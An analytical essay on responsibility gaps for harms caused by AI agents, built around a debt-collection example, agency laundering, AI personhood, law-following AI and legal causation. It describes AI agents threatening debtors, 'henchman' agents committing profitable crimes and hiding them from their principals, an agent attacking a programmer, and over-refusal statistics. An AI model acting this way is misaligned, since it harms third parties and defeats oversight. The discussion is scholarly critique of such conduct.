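Tracing supports blame only for harm the person could have foreseen at the earlier time. The captain meets this condition because he knew what drink does to people. In case C of the debt-collection example, the firm could easily have learned that its agent might threaten debtors, so the threats trace back to its carelessness. In case D, the threats trace back to a decision that was reasonable when the firm made it. Tracing may also change what the firm is to blame for, since carelessly deploying an agent that threatens debtors is a different wrong from threatening them, and perhaps a lesser one.

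Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone could accept responsibility in advance. In return for the prestige of a high office, its holder would agree to answer for whatever the machine goes on to do. This addresses Sparrow's worry that holding the officer responsible would be unfair, since the officer has agreed to the terms. It also gives the victims someone to question. It is less clear that an agreement can make anybody guilty. A father who promises to pay for whatever his son breaks is not guilty of vandalism when the son breaks a window. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also thinks the problem can be solved, through the military chain of command, which already distributes responsibility among many people.

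More sceptical critics deny that these cases involve anything beyond ordinary negligence. Either somebody failed to take reasonable care and is responsible, or everybody took care and the harm was an accident. Matthias himself describes such an accident, in which a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. He accepts that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss. If that is tolerable, it is hard to see why the same loss threatens morality when the vehicle steers itself.

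Sparrow's example of the surrendering soldiers is the best answer to this. Something chose to kill the soldiers, and for a reason, whereas no one chose to put a hole on Mars. The soldiers' families would feel wronged, not just unlucky.

### The wish to punish someone

The legal philosopher John Danaher calls what those families would face a "retribution gap". When a harm looks like the result of a decision, people want somebody punished, and many philosophers think they are right to want this. As machines make more decisions, there will be more such harms, often with no fitting target for punishment, because the machine cannot deserve it and the people around the machine may not either. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection to military robots, and credits Sparrow with its fullest version. One of Danaher's worries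 is that people will punish a scapegoat instead.

A retribution gap is narrower than the gap Matthias described because it concerns only deserved punishment. A firm could pay its victims in full and explain itself at length without closing it. Danaher has also urged philosophers to learn from lawyers. His 2016 IEET post, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, works through the legal theorist Neha Jain's survey of doctrines under which a human might be responsible after all.

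He later argued that some gaps may be welcome. Some choices are tragic because whoever makes them will do something regrettable whatever they choose. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it might face such a choice. People sometimes cope by handing the choice to somebody else, who then has to live with it. Handing it to a machine could spare everyone that burden, but only if we accept that nobody is to blame for the result.

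The argument has some force where every option is bad and somebody has to choose. It doesn't help the debt-collection firm, which can collect debts without threatening anyone. Even in the hospital, someone has to decide how the machine ranks patients, and the relatives may still ask for the reasons. The gap Danaher welcomes is therefore a gap in blame, and the hospital would remain answerable for its policy.

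### Agents that hire people

*The AI Criminal Mastermind*, by the legal scholar Joshua Krook, applies the responsibility gap to AI agents that hire people through online labour platforms to do physical work. One platform, RentAHuman, exists for this purpose. A listing from February 2026 asked for someone to meet an agent's user at the door of a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi. Krook argues that the same arrangement could be used to commit a crime, because a worker who sees only one small task may not know its purpose. His introduction sets out three scenarios in which it is unclear who would be responsible.

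In the first, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up a pyramid scheme and hires people to register a company and organise meetings. When the user checks back some weeks later, the scheme is running. According to Krook, the user lacked intent and so is not criminally liable, the developer did not foresee the crime, the agent is not a legal person, and the workers may have known nothing.

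This gap is real for crimes that require intent. But the user also gave an agent an open-ended goal and the means to pay people, then left it alone for weeks. Whether that was careless depends on what users can be expected to know. Krook collects reports of agents going beyond their instructions, including one agent that published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. Every such report makes the next incident easier to foresee. Krook accepts that negligence law may cover more of these cases as the risks become common knowledge, so the gap in his first scenario should shrink.

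In the second scenario, an anonymous user hides behind a shell company or a private network connection while the agent commits a crime. Krook's table describes this user as prompting the agent to commit the crime, but lists them as not liable because their intent is unclear. If that description is right, the user is as guilty as any other instigator, and the only problem is that the police cannot find them. The effect on the victim may be the same as if no one were responsible, but better records and identification would solve this problem. Those measures would not help in cases where the agent's crime really surprised its user.

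In the third scenario, a user instructs a team of agents to commit a crime, and the agents divide the work among further agents and unknowing humans. Again there is no responsibility gap, because the user ordered the crime. Krook applies the doctrine of innocent agency to the workers and concludes that the chain of responsibility "moves upwards". He also considers a version in which the user wanted nothing illegal and the crime emerged from the agents' interactions. This version is the first scenario with more intermediate steps, which make the crime harder to foresee and the evidence harder to assemble.

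The body of the paper adds two more scenarios, bringing the total to five. Each has four parties, which makes twenty outcomes, and Krook counts nine in which a party is not liable. That count overstates the gap. The AI agent is one of the four parties in every scenario, so it accounts for five of the nine, and a victim needs only one of the parties to be liable.

Krook proposes, among other reforms, a law modelled on the United Kingdom's Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for the harm it does even if the keeper was not at fault. A user who knew that an agent was dangerous would be liable in the same way. Such a law would close much of the gap in liability, but it could not show that the user deserved blame, because liability under it does not depend on fault. Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of his argument, which makes it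 seem that a single remedy would have to fix both.

### Agency laundering

Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that the way to close the responsibility gap is to confront the big technology companies and rich people who "can afford to ignore every rule". His 2004 complaint was about a lack of control, but people who can ignore the rules control what they do and escape the consequences. His newer complaint is therefore closer to the second account, on which somebody is responsible but hard to see.

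Rubel and colleagues give the most exact version of that account. They define an agent *a*, which may be a person or an organisation, as laundering its agency when all five of these conditions hold.

1. *a* is morally responsible with respect to some domain *X*.
2. *a* brings it about that *b*, which can be a process, a person or some other entity, has some causal responsibility with respect to *X*.
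3. *a* attributes morally relevant qualities to what *b* does, such as relevance, neutrality or reliability. It may do so openly or by implication.
4. By means of 2 and 3, *a* obscures the extent of its own causal responsibility with respect to *X*.
5. Because of 4, *a* fails to account adequately for events within *X* for which it is morally responsible.

A department chair who hands an unpopular decision to a committee meets all five conditions. She has authority over the curriculum, she gives the committee a part in the decision, she presents it as neutral, and people no longer see her part in it. When the losing side complains, she explains why there was a committee but not why she chose those members.

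The fifth condition separates laundering from honest delegation. Suppose another chair also expects a committee to abolish the subject, because almost everyone in the department wants it gone. She appoints one anyway, since she believes departments should govern themselves. The first four conditions may hold for her too. But she only has to account for setting up the committee, and she can do so truthfully. The two chairs might write identical emails, so an outsider would have trouble telling them apart.

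Facebook's advertising system is their clearest real case. In 2017 ProPublica reporters found that it let advertisers target a category called "Jew hater", which came from what users wrote in their profiles and had more than 2,200 members. The system flagged this audience as too small and suggested adding others, including "Second Amendment". Facebook approved the reporters' advertisement with minor changes. When the story came out, the company explained that algorithms had created the categories. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, wrote that "we never intended or anticipated this functionality being used this way".

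Rubel and colleagues accept that this was true but argue that Facebook still laundered its agency. The company is responsible for its advertising platform. It let an algorithm assemble the audiences, and by selling them without human review it implied that they were suitable. That drew attention to the algorithm and away from Facebook's decision to save on labour by supervising it so little. Facebook needed to explain why it let the categories run unchecked, but Sandberg's statement is only about what it intended them for.

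One could object that Facebook might owe the public less than the first condition assumes. Rubel and colleagues reply that laundering requires only some general responsibility in the area, and that a company can launder its agency even if it has otherwise met its duties. On this view, laundering is a separate wrong from the harm, so proving that a company laundered its agency does not prove that it was to blame for the harm.

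Rubel and colleagues use Uber to show that a company can use similar software with or without laundering responsibility. Uber's app encourages drivers to keep working, sometimes by reminding them that they are close to an earnings goal. Critics call these reminders manipulative, but Uber has been open about using them to keep drivers on the road, and Rubel and colleagues find no laundering. The app also tells drivers when it expects "surge" prices, which are higher fares at busy times. A driver who follows such a message to Times Square on New Year's Eve might find that fares are back to normal because so many other drivers have come. Travis Kalanick, Uber's head at the time, said of surge pricing, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price."

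That remark makes the second case an example of laundering responsibility. Uber designed the pricing system, and its messages helped bring out the drivers whose arrival ended the surge. By crediting the market, Uber presented the disappointing fare as a fact that its app had merely reported. The debt-collection firm could do the same by saying that its agent only does what the data show to be effective.

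Claiming a responsibility gap can also be a way to launder responsibility. Rubel and colleagues take up Matthias's robot toy and suppose that the manufacturer sold it without fully testing whether it could knock over a toddler. They consider this negligence but not laundering, because nothing hides the manufacturer's part. If the manufacturer then says that machine learning is opaque and that nobody could have anticipated the injury, it obscures its part and meets the fourth condition. A firm that pleads a responsibility gap therefore has to show that it looked for the danger, not just that the technology is hard to understand.

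### Crumple zones and ethics sinks

The *b* in the definition can also be a person. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. That person protects the system, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In *The Responsibilities of Agents*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) connect this with laundering, using the example of an autonomous vehicle whose human supervisor has too little time to respond. They also cite Ben Wagner, who observes that people overseeing automated systems may be tired, hurried or badly trained, and so "have responsibility but little agency".

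The debt-collection firm could create a crumple zone cheaply by having one employee approve the agent's messages, at several thousand an hour. After a scandal, it could dismiss that employee. Krook's anonymous user may do something similar without planning to. Krook points out that the hired workers could be the only humans the police can identify, which gives the police a strong incentive to find a way to hold them responsible.

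The person in the crumple zone is sometimes at fault. The backup driver in the Tempe crash, for example, was distracted. But a company had decided to make the safety of its experiment depend on one person staying alert, and the driver's fault doesn't settle whether that decision was reasonable. The risk of creating crumple zones also counts against taking on responsibility in advance, because an officer who signs for whatever the machine does, without the power to keep it out of action, is there to take the blame.

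Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, describe blame moving in the opposite direction, onto the machine. They define an "ethics sink" as a responsibility gap masked by the mistaken belief that something is a moral agent. If a benefits office tells a claimant that "the system" refused the application, and everybody treats this as a decision by some kind of official, nobody asks which person is responsible. Schmitz and Bryson deny that AI makes such sinks inevitable. An official can check a model's work without understanding its internals. For example, if a model marks where two documents disagree, the official can read them and see whether it is right. An institution can choose systems that allow this kind of checking and keep a named human accountable for each decision.

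They aim to show that any institution whose design allows ethics sinks is "evidently negligent". If they succeed, the gap is less complete than their definition implies, because negligence is a ground for responsibility. Whoever designed or bought the system would be responsible for the sink, though their role is hidden.

None of this has to be deliberate. Rubel and colleagues say that their definition seems compatible with inadvertent laundering, though they leave its moral importance open. In one of their cases, the Houston school district dismissed teachers partly based on scores from a private company's software, which were supposed to measure each teacher's effect on test results. The district would not correct an error in one teacher's score, because it would have had to pay to rerun the whole analysis, which might have changed everyone else's scores. Officials may have believed that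 the scores were fair, but the teachers still had no way to find out whether they had lost their jobs for a good reason.

Johnston (2023), in *The Algorithm Decides*, adds that well-meant explanations can have the same effect when they make an opaque system easier to understand by describing it as if it were a person. This kind of laundering may deserve less blame than the chair's scheming, but it leaves the person affected just as unable to get an answer.

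### Where a gap could arise

The complete record of the debt-collection firm's instructions, messages and logs would settle whether no one is responsible or the responsible are hidden. In case A, the record contains an order to threaten debtors. In case B, it contains an innocent-looking instruction and evidence that the firm expected threats. Matthias's argument applies to neither case, because it depends on people being unable to foresee what the machine will do. This firm foresaw the threats, so any puzzle about who is responsible comes from concealment, even though the firm could not have predicted the wording of a message or which debtor would receive it.

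A gap can therefore arise only in C or D, and in C it is at most partial. The firm in C is to blame for ignoring an obvious risk, but there may be no one who deserves the heavier blame for meaning to frighten people. Only case D fits Matthias's description, and the disagreement there is partly about whether to call it an accident, as critics do, or a threat that nobody made, as defenders of the gap do. Both sides can agree that the firm owes the debtors an explanation, and the law can make the firm pay them without resolving that disagreement.

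This makes a real responsibility gap a poor means of laundering. Rubel and colleagues use "preemptive laundering" to mean setting up a system expressly to avoid being held to account. A firm that deploys an agent in the hope that it will make threats for which nobody can blame the firm has already considered those threats. If it thinks them likely, it is in case B. If it thinks them merely possible, it has noticed the risk and gone ahead, which is worse than the carelessness in case C. The firm in case D escapes blame only because it had no such aim.

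## The view that the AI should carry duties or liability itself

In case D of the debt-collection example, debtors receive threats that nobody ordered and nobody could have foreseen. Some lawyers would therefore treat the AI itself as the wrongdoer. People who say the AI should be responsible may mean that courts should convict and punish AI systems. They may mean that AI systems should become legal persons, which can own money and be defendants in court. Or they may mean only that the law should give AI systems duties, such as a duty not to threaten anyone, without giving them rights or property.

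An operator trying to launder responsibility would benefit from any of these changes if the AI replaced it as the responsible party, but would gain nothing if it remained responsible alongside the AI.

### Punishing the AI

Hallevy is the best-known defender of punishing AI, with his direct-liability model. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, take the idea seriously but reject it. They begin with Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which a program spent $100 in bitcoin each week on an online marketplace and had its purchases sent to a Swiss gallery for display. When the purchases included Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, the police seized the program and the goods. They later returned everything but the Ecstasy, and the prosecutor accepted that possessing the drug had been a reasonable way to start a public debate.

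That case is fairly easy, because prosecutors could have charged whoever supplied the bitcoin or hosted the exhibition. Abbott and Sarch then describe a harder one. Suppose that volunteers around the world write a program to buy necessities for college dorms, at first only from Amazon. It learns from its users that other websites are cheaper and that people have broader ideas of what counts as a necessity, and one day it buys Ecstasy. None of its developers could reasonably have foreseen this, and the program may not have an owner. Abbott and Sarch call such cases "Hard AI Crimes", in which a machine has in effect committed a crime and no identifiable person acted with criminal culpability.

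Punishing an AI system might do some good. A program does not fear deactivation, but the people who build it or profit from it might take more care if a conviction meant losing it. A conviction would also express society's condemnation of what happened. One objection is that a machine has no guilty mind. Abbott and Sarch reply that courts already convict corporations, sometimes for defective procedures that nobody can trace to one person's wrongdoing, and that some offences require no guilty mind. They claim only that legal culpability can differ from moral blame, not that AI systems are morally responsible. Sparrow would object that punishment has to make the offender suffer, but that requirement would seem to rule out convicting corporations too.

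Abbott and Sarch oppose punishing AI because of the consequences. It would confuse people about what kind of thing an AI system is, and it could harm innocent people who own the system or depend on it. It could also lead to "rights creep", in which treating AI systems as defendants creates pressure to give them a defendant's rights, and then others. Abbott and Sarch conclude that there is a coherent theoretical case for punishing AI, but that gentler reforms would bring much the same benefits. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, possibly with wider civil liability.

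Their definition of a Hard AI Crime covers only cases with no culpable person, so punishing the AI appears to add to human liability without replacing any of it. But someone has to decide which cases qualify, and the firm in case B would have every reason to claim that its case did. If the agent were convicted, the firm would lose one copy of a program and could describe the verdict as proof that the authorities had found the culprit. Courts could require prosecutors to rule out every human suspect before charging an AI system, but prosecutors would then have to investigate the firm just as they would without the new offence.

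### A defendant with its own money

A legal person is anything the law gives rights and duties, which can differ from one legal person to another. It does not need to be able to think. Companies are legal persons, and so is the Whanganui River in New Zealand. Most legal systems could also make AI systems legal persons. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

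The best argument for making the AI itself liable is that it gives victims a defendant that can pay. Suppose the law made every debt-collection agent a separate legal person and required it to have a million dollars in assets or insurance before it contacted anyone. A debtor who received a threat could sue the agent. She would have to prove that the agent had threatened her, but not that somebody at the firm had been careless or that a particular supplier's model was defective. She could collect in case D as easily as in case A, even if the firm had gone bankrupt. That would be an improvement for victims when many people have contributed to a harm.

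The benefit comes from the money, though, and the law can provide that without making the AI a legal person. It could require the firm to buy insurance that pays victims whether or not anyone was at fault. Most countries already require drivers to carry insurance without treating cars as legal persons.

Personhood can separate the agent's debts from the firm's, and this leads to the main objection. Suppose the firm puts $10,000 into its agent's account and the agent threatens 5,000 people. All of them could win their cases, but they would receive only two dollars each, and a court could not send the agent to prison instead. The firm would point out that the agent was a separate person, keep the money it had collected from debtors and start again with a new agent. An artificial person with no assets would be an ideal liability shield, and the operators with the riskiest plans would have the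 most reason to use one.

Lawmakers could demand more capital, but the money could later be withdrawn, and nobody knows in advance how much harm an agent will do. Courts can sometimes hold the people who control a company liable for its debts, but they rarely do, and they might have no rule for doing so with a new kind of legal person. Something similar happened with the International Tin Council, which governments created to manage the price of tin and which had its own legal personality. When it ran out of money in 1985, it owed hundreds of millions of pounds, and its creditors sued the governments. The House of Lords held in 1989 that the governments did not have to pay its debts.

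A law could avoid this outcome by making the agent liable alongside the operator. Personhood would then add a responsible party, but operators would have much less reason to want it, and victims would gain little that compulsory insurance could not give them. If the agent were liable *instead* of the operator, the law itself would launder the operator's responsibility. Legislatures have so far been wary of AI personhood. The European Parliament dropped the idea in a resolution of October 2020. Idaho has passed a law against granting personhood to AI, and Utah passed a similar one in 2024.

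Such laws may not be enough, because an AI system might obtain some of the benefits of personhood through ordinary company law. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern described a method in 2014. A founder sets up a limited liability company, signs an agreement that the company will do whatever a program decides, and then withdraws, leaving the company with no human members. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki argues that legal entities without human controllers would flourish first in crime and terrorism, where having no human to arrest is a great advantage. As companies, they could trade and accumulate wealth while concealing that no human was in charge. LoPucki doubts that governments could stop them, because governments often do not know who controls the companies they register, and a company can escape one state's rules by moving to another.

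It is disputed whether courts would let a company without members carry on. If they did, the debtors would have nobody behind the company to sue for what it did. But the founder's own conduct would still be open to question if he set up the company and gave control of it to a program he expected to threaten people. Resigning would only end his responsibility for running the company.

### Duties without personhood

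*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving AI agents duties but no property. This would not create a separate pool of money that operators could use to limit their own liability. The proposal responds to a worry about loyal agents, which consistently act for the benefit of their principal, the person who gives them instructions. A loyal agent may still break the law, and the paper uses the term "AI henchman" for one that will do so whenever this serves its principal.

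A competent AI henchman would avoid crimes that were easy to trace or not worth the risk, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, but it would commit profitable ones. In some respects it would be better at this than a human accomplice. It would have no selfish reason to testify against its principal in return for a lighter sentence, and its memory might be erasable. It might even hide its crimes from its principal, who could then plausibly deny knowing about them. Such an agent would suit the firm in case B, which wants higher recoveries and would rather not hear how the agent achieves them.

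O'Keefe and colleagues expect demand for AI agents that will break the law for their users. Most people would be horrified if their agent seriously harmed someone for their benefit, but many might not mind if it broke the law in minor ways. To the customer, every built-in refusal to break the law is "a tax on the principal's goals", so developers have a commercial reason to leave such refusals out.

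Human employees differ from software partly because they have no duty to obey an unlawful order and are personally liable for carrying one out. If software does the job instead, this protection disappears, and the victim may also have one fewer defendant to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner who will suffer permanent damage to his eyesight unless he takes medicine every day for a month. After he is rude to a guard, the warden makes an example of him by forging a note from the prison doctor telling the pharmacist to stop the medicine.

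A federal statute lets the prisoner sue the warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay the damages on the warden's behalf, even though the prisoner cannot sue the state. Suppose instead that an AI agent runs the prison and forges the same note. The statute applies only to a "person", and the agent is not one. The state is still immune and the pharmacist believed the note, so the prisoner has nobody left to sue.

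In this example, replacing a human with an AI agent removes liability instead of just hiding it. But that result depends on the state having unusually strong immunity, and the example leaves out the official who put the agent in charge of the prison, who might be to blame for that choice. Courts require deliberate indifference in such cases, so the prisoner would probably have to show that the official knew of the danger.

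### Making the agent a legal actor

O'Keefe and colleagues respond by proposing "law-following AI". The law would impose duties on AI agents directly. It would also require people, at least in high-stakes settings such as government, to use only agents designed to fulfill those duties. An agent would remain loyal within the law and refuse illegal orders. The AI warden would not forge the note, and the debt-collection agent would not threaten anybody, whether it was told to "threaten them" or to "raise recoveries".

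For an agent to have duties, the law has to treat it as what O'Keefe and colleagues call a "legal actor", meaning something that can take actions of its own and has duties that those actions may breach. Legal persons have both rights and duties, but the two need not go together. Young children, for example, have many rights and few duties. An AI agent could have duties and no rights, because it can read the law, reason about it and change its behaviour accordingly. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to a knife that could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade. It would be reasonable to require that knife to retract, even though we do not blame ordinary knives for stabbings.

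They acknowledge the disturbing precedent of enslaved people, who had legal duties and almost no rights, and explicitly reject it as a model. They also leave open whether some AI systems might one day have interests that the law should protect.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, points to what may be a better precedent, Spain's *entidades sin personalidad jurídica*, or entities without legal personality. In Spanish tax law, for example, an estate that no heir has yet accepted can owe tax although it is not a legal person. This shows that duties without full personhood are workable. But an estate contains property and will eventually have heirs. An AI agent may have nothing with which to meet its obligations, so the Spanish example does not show how its creditors would be paid.

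Many legal duties also depend on a state of mind, and people disagree about whether an AI system can have one. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could infer what an agent "knew" from the information it received, or what it "intended" from its instructions and written reasoning, although such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. They also suggest that the law could drop the mental element for AI agents. For example, an agent would breach its version of a fraud law if it made a false statement to obtain property and a reasonable person with the same information would have expected harm to result.

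Some critics object that talk of AI agents' duties distracts from the humans behind them. O'Keefe and colleagues deny that they are deflecting responsibility from developers and users, and their enforcement proposals support them, since the penalties would fall on people. A developer might have to take reasonable care that its agents follow the law, and a user might be liable for knowingly employing a henchman. Government agencies might have to test an agent before deploying it. Courts could let people out of contracts that a henchman had talked them into.

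The agent's duties might even make it easier to sue the operator. An employer is liable for what an employee does only if the employee has committed a legal wrong. An AI agent with no duties cannot commit a wrong, so the argument for holding the firm liable as an employer is missing a step. Treating the agent as a legal actor would supply that step. This proposal therefore gives the agent duties without relieving the operator of its own, which punishing the AI or making it a legal person cannot be relied on to do. But the agent would not itself compensate victims. If the firm is insolvent or immune, they are no better off unless the legislature also lets them sue someone else. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that Congress could create a right to sue the federal government for harm done by its own AI henchmen.

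### Which laws, and whose reading of them

An agent that follows the law needs a way to decide what the law requires. If it relies on its own judgment, it may reach odd conclusions and act on them in thousands of places at once. It could instead predict what a court would decide. But some rules that bind the government are unlikely to come before a court, and a prediction can be accurate for the wrong reasons. An agent might correctly predict that its principal would win because it could hide the evidence or persuade the president to grant a pardon. O'Keefe and colleagues would exclude such considerations, just as a federal court predicting a state court's ruling is not allowed to consider that one of the state judges is easy to bribe.

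Whoever interprets the law for AI agents would also gain a great deal of power. If every agent followed the courts, a single judge's ruling could change how all of them behaved at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes about the law governing such agents to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. Inside the executive branch, the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind officials. An agent that accepted all of them would be a poor safeguard against a lawless president, but rejecting any would mean overruling an elected official. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a law requiring agents to do so would be constitutional.

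The law may also be unjust. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that many immoral acts are legal and that the law sometimes compels people to do wrong. They still prefer aligning agents with the law to aligning them with values chosen by a developer, because in a republic the law has more legitimacy than any other single source of values. That argument is much weaker where citizens have no say in making the laws. A perfectly obedient agent would help a dictatorship enforce its decrees, including ones that human officials might quietly fail to carry out. The proposal does not forbid agents to reason morally as well, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to develop. But giving an agent more freedom to disobey laws it considers unjust makes it less of a law-following agent.

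A firm could have its AI agent treat debtors cruelly in ways the harassment rules don't cover. The agent's good legal record would then make the firm look careful, even though the firm was choosing to treat debtors that way.

A cautious agent may refuse too much. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4.5 correctly refused between 85% and 99% of the forbidden requests in its tests, but complied with only 71% to 85% of the permitted ones. A debt-collection agent with a similar record would refuse to send many legal reminders, and the firm might look for a less scrupulous supplier. O'Keefe and colleagues do not want agents to obey every law strictly. They care far more about murder than about jaywalking, and they would sometimes let an agent do something that might turn out to be illegal. Each exception makes the agent more useful, but an operator could also exploit it.

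No one can yet guarantee that an agent will do what its designers intend. O'Keefe and colleagues note that developers' methods for shaping their models' behaviour often fail. They add that making agents do what their principals want would not be enough, since a faithful agent would act as a henchman for a criminal principal.

### Refusing to be one of the many hands

Some developers already train their models to refuse certain orders. OpenAI's published rules forbid its models to engage in illegal activity. *Claude's constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe how its Claude models should think and behave, relies more on judgment. Under it, Claude should hold direct harms to a higher standard than harms that occur through someone else's free choice. In its analogy, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a student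 who later breaks in. Claude should also hold actions it takes on its own initiative to a higher standard than those it is instructed to take.

In the debt-collection example, sending a threat would be a direct harm, because no other person's choice comes between the agent's message and the debtor. The constitution holds Claude to a stricter standard for uninstructed acts than for instructed ones, so the standard is stricter in case B, where the agent would have to think of the threats itself, than in case A, where the firm orders them. An operator that keeps its instructions vague to protect itself would therefore be relying on the agent to do something its training discourages even more strongly than obeying an explicit order to send threats. However, the standard concerns Claude's conduct and does not reduce the operator's share of responsibility in either case.

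The constitution also says that illegitimate attempts to seize power have always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and employees, any of whom might refuse. If AI systems did their work, that check would disappear. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands such attempts need and to refuse to help, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review's online edition, quotes the passage, which compares Claude to a soldier who will not fire on peaceful protesters and to an employee who will not break antitrust law.

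O'Keefe and colleagues make the same argument about coups. On a smaller scale, an agent that refuses would bring back the obstacle that the debt-collection firm removed when it replaced its human collectors.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models applies only for as long as the company wants it to, because the company wrote it and can rewrite it. It covers only the mainline, general-access models, and Anthropic says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. A critic writing in Lawfare objects that a real constitution allocates power and protects people from those who rule them, which Anthropic's document does not set out to do. A debtor threatened by a Claude model could cite the constitution as evidence of how the model was supposed to behave, but the document does not give her anyone new to sue.

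## Whether an AI's own choice breaks the chain of causation in law

A debtor who sues a collection firm over a threat made by its AI agent has to prove that the firm caused her harm, and a prosecutor may have to prove the same. The firm could reply that it only started the agent, which then chose to threaten her. Lawyers call a later act an intervening act if it breaks the chain of causation, meaning that the earlier actor no longer counts as the cause of the harm. If an AI system's choice could do this, an operator could remove its liability, and not merely hide it, by leaving the choice to the system.

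### Factual and legal causes

A defendant's conduct is a factual cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened but for that conduct. The debt-collection firm meets this test in all four cases, but so do the supplier that trained the agent and the debtors who fell behind on their bills. The Court of Appeal made the same point in *R v Wallace* (2018), an English murder case about an acid attack on a former partner. The victim would not have died without the attack, but he also would not have died if he and his attacker had never met.

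To be a legal cause of death in English homicide cases, the defendant's act must have contributed significantly, meaning more than minimally, but it need not be the only or main cause. Judges also distinguish conduct that brings about a result from conduct that only creates the circumstances in which it happens. In *Wallace*, the Court of Appeal described a comprehensive test of causation as elusive, accepted that value judgments affect the answer, and quoted the UK Supreme Court's warning that causation can mean different things in different areas of law. So an AI's choice might conceivably break the chain of causation in a homicide trial but not in a pollution case.

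### A free, deliberate and informed act

*Causation in the Law*, by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, is the standard book on this subject. Their best-known rule is that a person who creates a situation is normally not responsible for the result when a second person exploits it. The rule applies if the second person's act is free, deliberate and informed, and the two are not acting together. For example, if a man leaves a ladder in his garden and a thief uses it to burgle the neighbour's house, the man is normally not responsible for the burglary.

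The House of Lords applied this rule in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died soon afterwards. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter, but the Lords quashed the conviction because Bosque knew what he was doing and chose to do it. The lower court had asked when a supplier is guilty of manslaughter in such circumstances, and the Lords answered, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult never." Kennedy was still guilty of supplying the drug.

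The Lords began from the law's general assumption that people have free will, then listed the exceptions, including children, people who are not fully responsible for their actions, and anyone acting under duress or by mistake. Many of the innocent agents in the older cases fit these exceptions. For example, the boy who gave the baby laudanum was a child and was mistaken about what he was giving.

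The Court of Appeal case *R v Pagett* (1983) began in June 1980, when David Pagett, armed with a shotgun, abducted Gail Kinchen, who was 16 and pregnant by him, and took her to his flat in Birmingham. When armed police surrounded the building, he pushed her ahead of him up a dark staircase and fired at two officers. They fired back instinctively, unable to see that he was using her as a shield, and three of their bullets hit her. She died, and a jury convicted Pagett of manslaughter although he had fired none of the shots that killed her.

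His appeal failed because the police's actions did not break the chain of causation. Neither a reasonable act of self-defence nor a reasonable act in the performance of a legal duty breaks the chain, because the defendant's own wrongdoing causes both.

*Wallace* goes further than *Pagett*. The acid attack left Mark van Dongen paralysed and in constant pain. More than a year later he asked doctors in Belgium to end his life, and they lawfully did so. The trial judge withdrew the murder charge because he considered the request and the doctors' injection to be free choices. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that a jury could find that the request was a direct response to the injuries and lacked the "free and unfettered volition" that the rule presupposes, even though the doctors had certified it as voluntary under Belgian law. The jury at the retrial acquitted the attacker of murder, so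 the ruling establishes only what a jury may decide. But it means that a considered decision can still be unfree in the sense that matters for causation.

### Foreseeable and ordinary events

Courts sometimes focus less on what kind of actor intervened than on whether the intervening event was the kind of thing to expect. The leading English example is the House of Lords' decision in *Empress Car Company (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority* (1998). The company kept a diesel tank in a yard that drained into a river in Wales. According to Estates Gazette's report, the tank's tap had no lock, and in March 1995 an unknown person opened it and emptied the tank.

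The stranger was probably acting deliberately and had nothing to do with the company, so on Hart and Honoré's rule the company had a promising defence. The Lords still upheld its conviction for causing the pollution. According to the LCCSA's summary (1998), the important part of the ruling is the distinction between ordinary and extraordinary acts. Lord Hoffmann, who gave the main speech, considered vandalism a normal and familiar fact of life, unlike a terrorist attack. This test is not quite the same as foreseeability, because an event can be ordinary even if a particular company had no special reason to expect it.

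*Empress Car* concerned a strict offence, one requiring no proof of fault, which Parliament had created to protect rivers. Courts have not applied its approach widely. Casemine's *Establishing Personal Autonomy in Unlawful Act Manslaughter* notes that in *Kennedy* the Lords criticized the Court of Appeal for misapplying that approach to a drug death.

In American civil law, foreseeability matters more. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law of civil wrongs, limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. In one of its illustrations, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. He was careless because she might shoot someone, and the broken toe did not result from that risk, so he is not liable for it. If she had shot someone, he would be liable even though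 she pulled the trigger. The same standard applies when an adult deliberately causes the harm. A landlord who never repairs the lock on a building's front door may be liable when an intruder attacks a tenant, because the lock is there to keep intruders out.

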